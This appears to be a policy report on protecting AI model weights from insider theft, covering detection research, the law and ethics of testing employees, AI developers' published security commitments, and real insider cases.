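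The results also varied widely with the model and the data. On the same version of CERT and with the same instructions, one model had a false alarm rate of 2.2 per cent and another had 64 per cent. A third model had rates of 1.9 per cent on one version of CERT and 16 per cent on another. Li and colleagues also deployed their system at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, where it left security staff with about 90 per cent fewer log samples to analyse. That reduction is of little use if the discarded samples included the thefts, and they don't report how much misuse the system caught there.

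*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two models on 381 ordinary logs and four that contained threats. Both found all four, but one had a false alarm rate of just over 10 per cent, or roughly ten false alarms for every real one. The paper points out that a model could score almost perfect accuracy here by never raising an alarm. A system can also have very few false alarms because it detects almost nothing. In *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026), demanding several kinds of evidence before an alert cut false alarms on CERT from about 80 a day to 6. Another method got them down to 0.4 a day but caught practically nobody. (The paper wrongly describes CERT as real company data.)

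*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten language models on 51 days of records from a simulated company. All ten detected both insiders in the main test, but two detections out of two support a detection rate of only about 22 per cent or more, by the formula used for exercises. In an earlier period when nobody was misbehaving, most of the models flagged about one of the 48 innocent employees, while one flagged 39. Eight of the ten also flagged an employee whose login an insider had stolen, which at a real developer would have led investigators to pursue the victim as well as the insider. The other two cleared him because they detected that his normal work had continued from his usual device at the same time.

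The main test also left out a third insider, a careless employee who had exposed a password once. The first stage of screening passed on only people with two separate warning signs, so it could never have caught him, and Flynt had to add a separate scan for such cases. Requiring two signs reduces false alarms but is dangerous for model weights, because the whole theft could be a single large transfer.

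Some of a detector's apparent skill may come from recognising types of people instead of misuse. Angdembay trained language models on CERT records of innocent workers and scored each day by how badly the model predicted it. The score included details such as the worker's role and simulated personality. When Angdembay scored only what people did, the chance that an insider's day of misuse outranked one of the same person's normal days rose from 68 to 85 per cent. This problem is hard to see in the usual evaluation, because more than 99 per cent of its comparisons are between days of different people.

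The most encouraging recent figure comes from real companies, though it concerns attacks in general. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers at 208 organisations judged 80 per cent of the 1,088 alerts they graded to be correct. Customers chose which alerts to grade, and the figure does not account for attacks that the software missed. The software seems to look for further signs of attack in incidents where other tools have already raised an alert. If so, real attacks are much more common among the cases it examines than in ordinary staff activity, and it is closer to the second check described above than to a system that monitors everyone.

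Newer models will probably read logs better than the ones in these tests, and a lower false alarm rate would help a great deal. But the developer would have to measure that rate on its own staff, because it can't be inferred from CERT or another company's results.

### Decoys

Nobody has a reason to open a decoy, such as a fake copy of the weights filled with random numbers, so the developer can treat any attempt to open it as an alarm. This avoids much of the base-rate problem, because the software doesn't have to judge whether somebody's normal work looks suspicious. Most of the remaining false alarms come from curious staff and from backup or search programs that open every file. The developer can exclude those programs from the alarm.

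A decoy works only if the thief accesses it. A thief who picks at random among one real copy and four convincing decoys has an 80 per cent chance of opening a decoy first. A researcher who works with the real copy every day knows where it is and has no reason to open the others, so their chance is close to zero. This may explain the doubts about decoys that RAND reports among experts.

Decoys should work better against people who have to search for the weights, such as an outsider using a stolen password or an employee from another team. They cost little, and an alarm from one deserves an immediate response. But the absence of an alarm is very weak evidence that nobody is stealing, and a developer shouldn't count decoys as protection against the people who use the weights.

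### Researchers who move large files every day

The office experiments apply best to staff whose jobs don't involve the weights. If someone in finance starts browsing research servers, ELICIT's approach should work, because Maloof and Stephens designed it to find people who collect information outside their duties. A researcher who steals the model they are working on doesn't fit that description. Caputo, Maloof and Stephens point out in *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* that even correctly set access controls don't protect against "rogue employees who legitimately need to access sensitive information".

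The amount of data a researcher moves is also a poor warning sign. A researcher may copy terabytes between storage and training machines every day, and anomaly detection will learn that this is normal. A compressed copy of the weights could be much smaller than an ordinary day's transfers. Research work is also irregular, and the start of a new training run may look unlike anything the person has done before. A team of ten people with different jobs is too small for a reliable comparison. The false alarm rate for researchers could easily be higher than for office workers.

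People whose jobs cross many parts of an organisation cause a disproportionate share of false alarms. In ELICIT's test, non-technical administrative staff made up 10 per cent of users but 39 per cent of false alarms, making them nearly six times as likely as other users to cause one. Harmless administrative activity was also a common source of false alarms in Microsoft's results. At an AI developer, the engineers who maintain storage and computing clusters have similarly broad work, and they are among the people best placed to steal the weights. If analysts get used to dismissing alerts about these engineers, they will be more likely to miss a real theft by one of them.

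Speed is another difference. ELICIT scored people by the day, and PRODIGAL's methods scored them by the day or the month. That is fast enough to detect someone who collects documents for weeks, but too slow to stop a theft that takes minutes.

Weights are easier to monitor than office documents because they are a small number of very large files in places the developer should know. The developer can check whether an unapproved program read the weights, whether a copy has a matching approval, and whether data went to an approved destination. These checks don't depend on what is normal for a person, so a researcher's unusual working habits shouldn't set off alerts. The developer can then focus anomaly detection on what these checks miss, such as an administrator changing the logging at an odd time.

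Developers can't assume that vetting and watchful colleagues will catch what monitoring software misses. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, warn that many personnel security practices have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence".

A developer can measure its own false alarm rate quite easily by running the software on several months of existing logs and having analysts investigate every alert. This requires no simulated thefts and gives thousands of judgements even for a group of 100 people. The detection rate is much harder to measure because it depends on simulated thefts, and there will be few of them. A developer that says monitoring protects its weights should at least be able to give the false alarm rate for the people who can access them and the number of simulated thefts behind any detection rate it quotes.

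## Legal, ethical and practical limits on testing employees

A developer that has estimated its detection rate from only a handful of simulated thefts could run more, but each covert exercise involves employees who never agreed to take part. How much an exercise can harm them depends on what it tests. In a system test, a tester who knows about the exercise tries to take a stand-in file, and the developer checks whether the controls and alerts work. In a procedure test, the developer checks whether employees who don't know about the exercise follow a rule, such as reading an export request before approving it. In a temptation test, the developer gives a particular employee a reason or an opportunity to steal and watches what they do.

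"Insider testing" can refer to system tests, temptation tests or procedure tests. There is a strong case for system tests but a weak one for temptation tests. Procedure tests are acceptable under conditions that take some care to meet.

### The case for and against each test

System tests raise the fewest objections because the tester has agreed to take part and, if the target is software, nobody has to trick a colleague. An employee may still find it hard to refuse a manager's request, so a developer can ask for volunteers, let them withdraw without giving a reason, and promise in writing not to discipline them for anything within the agreed scope. But a system test can't show whether the people around the software do their jobs.

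Procedure tests work best unannounced, since almost everyone reads a request carefully when they know someone is checking. The objection to unannounced tests is that they deceive people. An approver who accepts a bad request may feel humiliated, and may then delay legitimate requests for weeks. An analyst who sees a friend apparently stealing the weights may spend a night believing the friend is a criminal, and may tell other people.

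The usual answer to objections to unannounced exercises is for the developer to tell staff in general terms that it runs them, and to promise not to punish individuals who fail. This meets only some of the objections. Staff know the conditions they work under and can object to them, and nobody loses their job for failing. But it does little to prevent embarrassment in a team of five, where everybody can work out who approved the request, and nothing to prevent suspicion of the tester while the exercise is running.

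A security team can test approvals less deceptively by telling approvers that a small share of requests, say one in 50, will contain a planted error, and then counting how many they catch. This measures attention reasonably well without requiring anyone to exploit a friendship, but it doesn't measure whether an approver would question a request from a colleague they like.

The results of a temptation test would be very hard to interpret. Suppose that 1 employee in 1,000 would really sell the weights, that 90 per cent of such people accept the offer, and that 5 per cent of loyal employees also appear to accept it, because they are curious, confused or playing along to gather evidence. About 1 in 57 of the people who fail the test would then be disloyal. The 90 per cent is also optimistic, because a careful thief would suspect a trap. Supporters of these tests can still point out that bribery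 and recruitment are among the most likely ways to get at the weights, and that no other exercise measures whether staff would give in.

Temptation tests can also induce misconduct that would not otherwise have happened. In US criminal law, entrapment is a defence for people whom government agents induced to commit a crime they were not already inclined to commit. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the government had spent more than two years encouraging a man to break the law and could not prove that he had been inclined to do so beforehand. The defence would not normally apply to a private company acting alone, though it could matter if a government agency ran the exercise. The moral objection applies to companies too, because an employer that invents a buyer may induce wrongdoing by someone who would never have looked for one.

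If the developer has grounds to suspect a particular employee, it should investigate what that person has done. Singling someone out for a test without such grounds is unfair and may be counterproductive. Martin and Mercer note that most known insiders turned against their organisation after joining it, so a test that leaves loyal staff feeling betrayed could add to the risk it was meant to measure.

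RAND suggests that security teams stage suspicious approaches to employees, an exercise that falls between a procedure test and a temptation test. It can remain a procedure test if the developer measures only whether people report the approach. The developer would need to choose recipients at random from everyone with access, end contact after the first message, offer no money, and record only the share of people who reported it. Ignoring a strange message does not show that a person is willing to steal.

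### What phishing trials found

The best evidence on testing unwitting staff comes from simulated phishing, in which an employer sends its staff imitations of the emails that criminals use to steal passwords. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight monthly campaigns that UC San Diego Health sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The organisation randomly assigned employees to five groups. Those who clicked the link saw one of four styles of training page or, in the control group, only an error message.

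Training made very little difference, as the trained groups' failure rate was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. Failure rates ranged from 1.8 per cent for a fake message about an Outlook password to 30.8 per cent for one about vacation policy. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds.

The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from just under 10 per cent after the first month to 56 per cent by the end. At the average failure rate, nearly two-thirds would have clicked if everyone had been equally likely to fail each time. Some people were therefore more prone to click than others, but failure was much too common to blame on a few careless staff.

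An earlier trial had found that training could do harm. In *Phishing in Organizations*, a study from ETH Zurich, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company who each received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Half were assigned to see a training page if they fell for an email. That half clicked 3,593 times, 16 per cent more than the other half's 3,087, and took 27 per cent more dangerous actions, such as entering a password. Lain and colleagues suggest that the training may have given people a false sense of security. Short warnings at the top of suspicious emails cut clicks by 64 per cent.

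*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, 2025) is more encouraging. It reports that continuous simulations and training halved the rate of successful compromises within six months across 20 organisations and more than 1,300 employees. This is weaker evidence than the two large randomised trials, because the rate can fall over time when emails get easier as well as when employees' judgement improves. The San Diego results show how large the effect of email difficulty can be.

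Promising not to punish people may make them more likely to repeat their mistakes. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a university with 19,341 employees. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who had not. Hydari and colleagues attribute between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points of this gap to the earlier click and the training that followed it, and much of the rest to lasting differences between people. Employees who engaged with the training page repeated the mistake more than those who dismissed it, which would fit the idea that training without consequences emboldens people. Training pages that used emotional framing or clearly asked people to report suspicious emails largely removed the effect, so punishment isn't the only remedy.

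These trials suggest that when a developer tests whether its approvers read requests, the score will depend heavily on how convincing the fake request is, so a pass rate means little unless the developer also describes the request. Passing one test is weak evidence that someone will pass the next. When people fail, changing the software, for example to display a warning when a request is unusually large, will probably help more than retraining them.

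Phishing tests are a close match only for theft through stolen passwords. A phishing email imitates a message from a stranger or an impersonal department, and it tests whether someone makes a mistake. An insider exercise may use a real colleague with a real account and years of trust, and an approver who believes that colleague isn't necessarily careless. Lain and colleagues could argue that their emails exposed staff to no more risk than daily life, because staff regularly receive real phishing, but few employees receive a request from a teammate that turns out to be part of a staged theft.

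Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,100 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. A developer would be testing far fewer people. If it tests 20 approvers once each and two fail, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent. A test that small could show that there is a problem, but it would have almost no chance of showing whether a modest improvement in training had worked.

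### European and British law

In Europe, an employer needs a legal basis for collecting data about its staff, and consent seldom provides one. *Data protection and monitoring workers*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, explains that workers are likely to feel they have no choice. An employer would more often rely on its "legitimate interests", which means showing that the monitoring has a proper purpose, is necessary, and is not outweighed by workers' rights. Protecting model weights is clearly a proper purpose, but necessity is harder to show because the employer must use the least intrusive method that works. For example, planting an error in a request is less intrusive than staging a theft.

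Human rights law applies a similar proportionality test. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company dismissed an employee after reading his electronic messages. The Council of Europe's *Monitoring an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* explains that the Romanian courts failed to protect his private life, partly because they did not determine whether his employer had warned him about possible monitoring. Ropes & Gray's *The European Court of Human Rights sets out criteria for lawful monitoring* (2017) points out that monitoring must also be proportionate, even if the employer has a lawful policy and has given notice.

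Telling staff in general terms that exercises happen is close to a legal necessity. Without that notice, secretly recording how approvers and analysts respond could count as covert monitoring, which the ICO accepts only in exceptional circumstances. The employer should have grounds to suspect a crime or gross misconduct, senior managers should authorise the monitoring, and it should be as short and narrow as possible. A routine exercise fails the first condition because it tests people whom nobody suspects. If the employer has clearly told staff that exercises happen and that it records their responses, keeping the date secret is probably lawful.

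The ICO also wants employers to assess the effect on workers beforehand, and says workers should be able to see and challenge the results. A developer should avoid recording that someone "failed an insider test", because the note could mislead a future manager.

Rules on consulting staff vary by country. The ICO says employers should seek workers' views unless they have a good reason not to. The EU's data protection regulation lets member states set more specific employment rules by law or collective agreement (GDPR.eu, *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*).

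In Germany, an employer whose staff have elected a works council can introduce monitoring technology only with the council's agreement, and an arbitration board decides if the two sides can't agree, according to Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*. Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* notes that Germany's Federal Labour Court applies this rule to any equipment suitable for monitoring, whatever its purpose, although the law firm Luther translates the provision as covering devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". The rule would therefore very likely cover software that logs who copied the weights. A developer with German staff could agree the types of exercise and the safeguards with the council in advance without disclosing the dates and targets.

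### American law and discrimination

US law gives employers more freedom to monitor. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act bans intercepting communications unless one party consents, and it lets a company that provides an email system read the messages stored there. New York state law also requires employers who monitor email, telephone or internet use to tell new staff in writing. California bans recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, so a tester who secretly records a call with a colleague there could break the law.

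Labour law limits the scenarios that testers can use. The National Labor Relations Act protects the right of most non-managerial employees to act together over their working conditions, with or without a union. A tester who posed as a union organiser, or joined a private discussion about pay to look for disgruntled colleagues, could violate the Act. An order never to discuss an exercise after it has ended might also violate it, because being tested at work is arguably a working condition.

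Discrimination law matters because the insiders developers fear most may work for foreign governments, which makes it tempting to watch or test staff from particular countries. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans employment discrimination based on national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act restricts hiring and firing based on citizenship, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Britain's Equality Act treats nationality as part of race. Some US government work legally requires a security clearance, but a developer's own worries about a country do not create a legal requirement.

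Selecting employees for testing by nationality is also poor security. Suppose 300 employees have ties to a rival country and its intelligence service has recruited one of them. Extra scrutiny of the whole group would fall on 299 innocent people, and the service could recruit someone outside the group next time. It is better to select employees by their access, so that everyone who can copy the weights faces the same tests.

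Some detection rules single out foreign staff without mentioning nationality. An alert for logins from abroad, for example, will flag foreign staff who log in while visiting family. A developer can check for this by comparing false alarm rates between groups, but it must then handle sensitive data about its staff carefully.

### Whistleblowers

An employee who gathers evidence of a safety problem can look like a thief, because they may open files outside their normal work, save copies and contact outsiders, all of which insider monitoring looks for. Even if nobody intends to pursue whistleblowers, staff who know the company records everything may stay quiet. This is a current issue at AI companies. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that, according to a California State Assembly analysis, criticised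 companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about AI's risks.

California's SB 53 now protects some of these employees. Under the text that the California Legislature passed in 2025, a frontier developer may not prevent "covered employees" from disclosing certain dangers, or retaliate against them for doing so. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways.

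SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. For this purpose, such incidents include a theft of weights that results in death, injury or "damage to, or loss of, property". Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only the safety team. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees outside this group if they report a violation of SB 53.

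SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false statements about how they follow their own safety frameworks. Suppose a framework states that no single person can export model weights, but a tester does so alone during an insider exercise. A security engineer who knows this and sees the company repeat the claim would have a good case for whistleblower protection if they told the attorney general. A confidentiality agreement for the exercise can't lawfully prevent a covered employee from making that report.

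The protection against retaliation doesn't cover contractors, whom frontier companies often use for red-teaming, according to the Institute for Law & AI. An outside tester who finds a serious weakness could lose the contract for reporting it. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, though an employee can also sue for damages.

Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns internally and anonymously. If an employee reports from a company laptop, the developer's own logs could identify them. The Institute for Law & AI also points out that an employee acting in good faith can use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation if identified.

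A developer can reduce this problem by having an outside organisation run the channel and excluding visits to it from staff monitoring. If the channel accepts at most 10 MB per report, it is useless for stealing weights, which take up many gigabytes, though someone could still leak a research idea through it.

Developers also need good records of why they investigate people. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their punishment, SB 53 requires the developer to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. An alert threshold set months earlier and applied to everyone would help to prove that, but an analyst's decision to look into someone the week after they complained would not.

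### When an exercise goes wrong

In September 2019, two employees of the security firm Coalfire Labs were arrested inside an Iowa courthouse during a security test that the state's court system had hired them to do. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the testers, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, had permission to test physical security at five locations. Kennedy's *A Message of Support* recounts that they set off the alarm on purpose to time the response and waited for the police.

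Nobody had told the local police about the test, because warning them would have spoiled it. According to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026), six officers confirmed that the testers were working for the courts and told them they were free to go, but the county sheriff then arrived and decided within a minute to jail them. Diaz was the testers' lawyer, so this is their side of the story. Prosecutors charged both men with burglary and possession of burglary tools. Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020) reported that the charges were dropped early the next year and attributed the arrests to miscommunication between the police and the courts. In January 2026, the defendants in the testers' lawsuit agreed to pay them $600,000.

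The state courts had authorised the testers, but the county sheriff did not defer to that authorisation. Diaz calls the affair a "turf war" and says the courts distanced themselves from the testers once the trouble began. An AI developer may face a similar division of authority, because another company may own its data centre, run its cloud servers or employ its guards. Each company involved should agree to the exercise in writing, and someone senior enough to settle a dispute should be reachable at any hour. The contract should also commit the developer to defending its testers.

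Tests can also cause confusion inside a company. Lain and colleagues report that their partner company cancelled one simulated scam email, written in the chief executive's name, after it caused unwanted confusion. In a simulated theft of model weights, a team might shut down a training run to stop a theft it believes is real.

If exercises are frequent, staff may dismiss a real theft as a test, and a thief might claim to be a tester. Defenders should therefore treat every incident as real until the control team tells them otherwise through a contact they already have. They should never rely on a letter or phone number that the suspect supplies.

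A tester may also gain real access. Even if they never touch the weights, they may see colleagues' private messages, and they will know a working way past the controls. An employee will still have that knowledge after returning to their regular job. A second person should watch what the tester does, the tester's extra permissions should expire automatically, and the developer should fix the weakness quickly and limit who can read the report.

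Tests are hard to keep secret on a small team. In the ETH Zurich trial, employees' reports could reveal a new phishing campaign within minutes of its launch. Such fast reporting is excellent for security, but on a team of ten, the first person to recognise a test can end it for everyone. An unfamiliar tester also stands out, and friends may notice a familiar one behaving oddly. Varying the scenario helps. Lain and colleagues sent emails in random order at random times, and UC San Diego Health sent different emails to different groups in the same month.

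A developer cannot ethically threaten an employee's family or exploit their debts to see whether they give in. An exercise can instead begin with a volunteer who plays someone already under pressure, which tests the controls but not how people respond to threats. The developer can also have a volunteer call the company's emergency line with a scripted story about blackmail, where the person answering knows that some calls are tests. This shows whether the company would respond well, but a frightened employee might never call.

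### Safeguards and their cost in realism

| Safeguard | Harm it reduces | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly notice that unannounced exercises take place, without dates | Deception; unlawful covert monitoring | Staff may be slightly more alert than usual |
| No discipline or named results for failing a test | Humiliation; fear of losing a job | Staff may take exercises less seriously |
| Selection at random among people with the same access | Discrimination; singling out a suspect | Testers can't concentrate on the people a foreign service would approach |
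| A volunteer tester with written permission and an observer | Wrongful punishment; misuse of access | The tester has no real motive and may act more cautiously |
| Prior agreement with building owners, cloud companies and a police contact | Arrests; unnecessary emergency responses | More people could leak the plan |
| Prompt disclosure to anyone who suspects a named colleague | Wrongful suspicion; distress | The exercise can't fully test the later investigation |
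| A debriefing for everyone whom the exercise deceived | Loss of trust | The developer can't reuse the scenario on the same team |

Telling employees in general terms that they will be tested doesn't seem to make the tests much less effective. UC San Diego Health's employees knew that it sent simulated phishing emails, and more than half of them still clicked on one. The promise not to discipline people should state one exception, for real misconduct that an exercise uncovers. The ICO's guidance on covert monitoring makes a similar allowance for discoveries that no employer could reasonably ignore.

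Loss of trust is harder to measure. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK* quotes a finding that fewer than one in five people would be happy to join an employer they knew monitored its staff. AI researchers can choose from many other employers, so a developer that tests its staff harshly could lose some of the people it most wants to keep.

Disclosing the exercise promptly probably reduces realism the most, because a long covert exercise is also meant to test how staff investigate a suspect. The developer can preserve some of that realism by telling only the analyst who raised the alarm and asking them to carry on as if the theft were real. The control team should stop the investigation before anyone searches the tester's belongings or questions their friends.

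## What AI developers have disclosed and what real insider cases showed

Developers publish much more about the insider controls they have built than about how well those controls work. Outsiders can compare the published policies with a handful of real cases, several of which courts have not yet decided. Only one of the cases below definitely involved model weights, and the person who leaked them worked for a customer of the developer.

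### How Anthropic narrowed its promise on insiders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable, in steps called AI Safety Levels. For the third level, ASL-3, the first version called for controls that require several people, encouragement for staff to report risks, and a dedicated security red team to support insider testing. These measures resemble RAND's SL3 benchmark because Anthropic drew on RAND's study before it was published.

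In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced the list with a general test of whether Anthropic is "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights. Anthropic's page on the policy's history still lists the plans that the company published with that version (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic planned to plant fake weights as decoys, sweep its offices regularly for hidden surveillance devices, and have outside testers simulate sophisticated attacks, including insider attacks. It called these plans "non-binding", so insider testing, previously a commitment, was now only an intention.

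The change is defensible because a company that commits to a fixed list of measures years ahead may spend money on some that turn out not to matter, and because version 2.0 was more precise about which attackers the company should withstand. But an outsider can check whether an insider red team exists much more easily than whether a company is "highly protected".

Anthropic changed the scope again on 14 May 2025, in the same month that it first released a model under ASL-3. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A new footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excludes every sophisticated insider, along with anyone whom a state has compromised. It defines two kinds of insider:

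- A basic insider has neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights.
- A sophisticated insider has permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access.

Whether an insider counts as "sophisticated" depends only on access, not skill, so a new researcher who can request an hour's access is sophisticated and an expert hacker in the finance department is basic. The 2025 standard therefore covered staff who would first have to break in, but not the staff who could steal the weights most easily. RAND's SL3 covers lone insiders with significant access, so a company could meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

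Anthropic says it left state programmes that specifically target it out of ASL-3's scope because further tests should confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. That argument is weaker for leaving out insiders, because criminal and terrorist groups, which were in scope, could get the weights by bribing a researcher. In Anthropic's defence, a company has commercial reasons to keep the group with access small and well vetted. Stating the exclusion openly is also more useful to outsiders than making a promise the company can't keep.

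### What Anthropic built, audited and tested

Anthropic's controls went further than its promise. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the company's more than 100 new controls. Any employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time. The permission then expires automatically. This rule applies to the people whom the footnote excludes, though Anthropic did not claim that it was enough to protect against them. When it announced the measures, Anthropic listed protection against more sophisticated insiders among the things it would keep improving.

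Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and expected them to become tight enough to make undetected theft very difficult only "over time". It also planned to reduce the exceptions to its controls and the ways of bypassing them, which implies that some staff or systems were still exempt. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but a count of 100 controls gives little idea of how well they protect the weights, because the limits on outgoing data, potentially the strongest of them, were not yet at full strength.

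Outside auditors had examined part of the programme. Anthropic held a SOC 2 Type 2 attestation and an ISO 27001 certificate, among others, and reported that audits of its early ASL-3 design had produced important suggestions for improvement. The SOC 2 examination also tested whether controls operated, but Anthropic did not specify which of the new controls it covered. Version 2.2 of the policy also called for a sample-based audit of how the controls operated and regular independent tests by expert red teams.

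Anthropic reported using red-team exercises to simulate attacks and find oversights in its controls. It did not disclose the number of attempts, the detection rate, or whether any tester started with a staff account, so outsiders can't estimate how often it would catch an insider.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0, a complete rewrite that introduced public roadmaps of safety goals and reports on the risks from all its deployed models. It had updated the policy three more times by the end of May, reaching version 3.3, and its summaries of those updates mention no change on insiders. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request an outside review of a risk report. The old footnote excluding sophisticated insiders was therefore Anthropic's position in 2025, and citing it as the current position would be a mistake.

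### Whether cloud executives count as insiders

A developer's weights also sit on machines that other companies own. In November 2025, a critic argued publicly that this put Anthropic in breach of version 2.2. The argument had four steps:

1. The policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could order an espionage team to go after the machines, and a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights.
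4. Anthropic is therefore not protected against espionage teams at these three companies, and the policy makes no exception for them.

The critic put the chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk in the following year at about 6 per cent. They objected mainly that the policy promised something untrue. Others thought that figure much too high, since the theft would be a serious crime and would badly damage a cloud company that customers trust with their data.

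Anthropic employees replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in cloud environments just as it does elsewhere. They also said that the May 2025 amendment had put this threat out of scope, because people at a cloud company who have authorised access to the weights are sophisticated insiders.

The critic answered that almost nobody at a cloud company has authorised access, so the exclusion could not cover an executive who arranged a theft. But the footnote refers more broadly to access to "systems that process model weights", which could include anyone who can log in to the machines or walk up to them. The critic estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would expect 50 to 100. An Anthropic employee replied that they did not believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, but could not explain the footnote's wording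 and offered to argue for a clearer version.

The critic's reading of the text is more convincing. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", which few readers would take to include an executive at Amazon. Many definitions of an insider include contractors and partners with legitimate access, but an executive who has to arrange a break-in is not using legitimate access.

The dispute about hardware matters more than the one about what to call the thief, because it determines whether the weights are safe. A defender of the cloud companies pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that none of its own staff can reach customers' data, and that an independent security firm had found no gaps in the design. The critic replied that people with physical access to hardware have often defeated such protections. Neither point establishes whether the weights are safe on the machines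 that run Claude.

Anthropic's two-person rule wouldn't stop someone who opens up a server, because that person never submits a request. The ASL-3 report requires cloud partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders. Evidence that they do has to come from the partners, since an audit of the developer alone could easily miss those controls, just as METR's auditor left Amazon's controls out of its examination.

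### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's compliance page shows that its audits cover products such as ChatGPT Enterprise and the API. The company's best-known public statement about insiders came in October 2026, after it found a hidden recorder in its offices. In the statement, reproduced in Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026), OpenAI described a security programme designed for threats "from insider risks to cybercriminals to nation states". The company named no control on access to weights and cited no audit or exercise, which is understandable in a short announcement about a criminal case.

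Google DeepMind ties its security goals to RAND's levels. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could significantly help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. RAND's threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, so the SL2 recommendation did not cover threats from staff. Anthropic's 2025 standard likewise did not cover researchers who work on such a model every day. Google's actual controls may well be stronger than the level it recommends.

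### What happened in the real cases

The cases below differ a lot in how firmly anyone has established the facts.

| Case | What the person took, or allegedly took | Status | Weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer Linwei Ding, 2022–23 | Thousands of pages on AI chips and computing systems | A jury convicted him in January 2026 | No |
| Employee of a Mistral customer, January 2024 | A compressed copy of an older model | Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak | Yes |
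| Former xAI engineer, 2025 | Confidential files about the Grok chatbot | Allegation in a civil suit | Not established |
| Two former Google engineers and a relative, charged in 2026 | Secrets about a phone processor | Allegation in an indictment | No |
| OpenAI engineer, September 2026 | Recordings of meetings | Allegation; jury selection due in January 2027 | OpenAI reported no sign of it |

**Linwei Ding.** Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Former Google engineer indicted for stealing AI secrets to aid Chinese companies* (2024). They later expanded the case, and the Northeast Herald reported that a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The US Department of Justice described trial evidence that he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government by helping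 to develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

The 2024 indictment, which gives the fullest account of how Google found out, alleged that Ding began copying files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Google noticed another upload in December 2023, while he was in China, and he assured an investigator that he had deleted the files. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. It searched his past activity only after that, and found the earlier uploads about 19 months after they began.

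The logs were good enough to reconstruct the theft, but nobody had acted on them while it was under way. The indictment also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work. Even if the colleague saw this as a harmless favour, the allegation suggests a weakness in any control that relies on one employee to vouch for another.

A strict limit on outgoing data might not have stopped Ding, even though it would protect weights well. A few thousand pages are probably less than 1 GB, so they would fit within one month's quota in RAND's example. Even a heavily compressed copy of a 1 TB model would need about 63 times that quota. Ding's case is good evidence that staff can slowly remove documents from a company with strong security, but weaker evidence that they could do the same with a model.

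Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged two sisters who had worked at Google, and the husband of one of them, with stealing secrets about the company's Tensor chip. If the charges are proved, the case will matter for weight security mainly because of the family tie. Relatives at the same company could get around two-person approval without having to search for an accomplice.

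**xAI.** In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. xAI says it discovered the copying about two weeks later, in a review of security logs. If that is right, xAI detected the copying faster than Google had in its case, and soon enough to seek a court order against using the files. That would still have been too slow to protect weights, because a court order can't recall them. This account rests on xAI's allegations rather than a court's findings.

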